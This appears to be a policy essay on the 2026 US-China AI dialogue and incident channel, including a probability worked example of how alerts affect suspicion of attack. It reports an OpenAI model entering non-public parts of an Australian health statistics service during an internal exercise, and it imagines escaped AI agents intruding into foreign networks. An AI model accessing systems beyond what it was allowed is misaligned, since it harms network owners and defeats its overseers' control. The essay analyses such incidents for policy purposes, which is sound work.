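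Trump and Xi agreed to the channel during Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House also announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

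The Chinese announcement matched the American one in substance, but within a day or so of agreeing to the talks, the two governments had published different names for them. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents", and China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". When Americans mention an "SI incident", Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether the term refers to a chatbot failure or to a machine far more intelligent than people.

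The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Because officers who detect an intrusion into a military network are unlikely to contact the Treasury, military communications may matter as much as the AI channel.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set limits on the dialogue almost immediately, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control". An incident alert or an exchange of test methods would stay within those limits, but inspection of compute by an international agency probably would not.

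### Bessent's aim and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on November 10. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. He also told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human command as subjects, so these may be American hopes more than an agreed agenda.

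Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. They also discussed trade, drugs, online fraud, Iran and Taiwan, which left little time for the details of an alert system. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. Confidence-building measures are most useful when leaders lack that kind of personal trust.

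The two governments described the result differently. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. That account mentioned neither an agreement on military AI nor the incident channel.

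Bessent's wording also varied, and an imprecise reassurance can cause the kind of misreading it was supposed to prevent. He spoke once of "any military decisions" and another time of launching a "major military operation". Under the narrower version, a commander could approve an operation and then let drones choose their own targets. If China fields such drones, an American official who remembers the broader version may accuse Beijing of breaking its word, and Beijing could reply that it never published such a promise.

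Xi presented AI safety as one part of a wider relationship. In September the leaders had agreed to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for it. Among American arms control specialists, "strategic stability" usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Xi's use of the term also covers trade and cooperation against drugs and fraud, so the two sides would benefit from a shared definition of this term too.

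Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that a continued American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. Two days before Shenzhen, neither government had announced a separate date for the November round, and neither Bessent's account of the summit nor the Chinese one mentions a session. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

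Neither government has disclosed who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. The best clue to the threshold is the American proposal from before the September summit, which concerned AI incidents that amount to national security threats. That standard leaves much to judgment. A lab's managers may see an escaped agent as an embarrassing software fault, while the officials whose network it has entered see a national security threat.

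The 2026 AI incident channel lacks much of the routine work that went into the original hotline. American and Soviet operators staffed the hotline day and night and sent each other test messages every hour so that they would notice a fault before a crisis.

### An escaped agent, with and without the channel

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered the network of a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had much more reason to suspect an attack than Australia, an American ally, did.

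In a hypothetical case, Chinese defenders find skilled, fast intruders coming from American servers, in a network that holds little worth reading. The defenders have also heard about Pentagon talks on using AI to scan Chinese power grids for weaknesses. They estimate a 90 percent chance that the intrusion is a state operation.

**Without a channel.** The American lab needs several days to work out from its records what its agents did, and it tells its own government even later. Chinese officials see no reason to change their estimate, so they break into the lab's network to learn what the attackers are planning. American defenders find them and report a Chinese attempt to steal or sabotage a leading model. Both governments now have good evidence of an intrusion but misunderstand how it started.

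With a channel, the lab alerts Washington within hours, and Washington tells Beijing which agents escaped, which addresses they are using and when the lab will shut them down. A real attacker might send the same story as a cover. Suppose a government would send such a message after 80 percent of accidents but during only 10 percent of attacks. The message is eight times as likely after an accident as after an attack, so Beijing's estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 90 to 53 percent.

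Chinese defenders can also check part of the story, so its details matter as much as the warning. If the intrusion stops at the promised time in 90 percent of accidents but in only 20 percent of disguised attacks, seeing it stop lowers the probability of a disguised attack to 20 percent.

A channel can also do harm if the lab is slow to report an accident. Once Beijing expects a message after one, silence looks like evidence of an attack. With the same numbers, silence would raise the probability of an attack from 90 to nearly 98 percent, even though Washington might be silent only because nobody at the lab had told it. Before opening the channel, the governments would need rules that make companies report quickly, and a way to send a first message in which the sender admits how little it knows.

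A shared list of reportable events would also help. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries lack common criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical event as an attack.

### Would a greedy state benefit?

A greedy state could agree to all five measures in bad faith. It could study American test methods, learn from notices how far ahead the United States is, and report its own attacks as accidents. It would also gain time if the other government relaxed. Brezhnev's message to Carter about Afghanistan shows that a channel does not ensure honesty.

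The danger of a greedy state exploiting a confidence-building measure depends on what the measure gives away. Such a measure leaves a government's forces intact, so the government can keep improving its defenses and guarding its models while it talks. Lying also has a drawback for the greedy state. If attackers sent false accident reports as often as honest governments sent true ones, a report would no longer help its reader tell an attack from an accident, and the greedy state would lose its cover story. It might still accept that loss for one successful deception, particularly at the start of a war.

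The objection is much stronger against measures that reveal capability. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a government that learns its rival is nearly level may cut its own precautions. Detailed notices of training runs could have that effect even when both sides are honest, and a greedy follower could use them to decide what to steal. Limiting notices to a run's owner, date and rough size would reduce the danger but not remove it.

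Incident alerts carry less risk. If American AI agents are already inside a Chinese network, Chinese defenders may well find them anyway. An alert would reveal a little about one lab's failure, but it would make Beijing less likely to respond to an accident with an attack.
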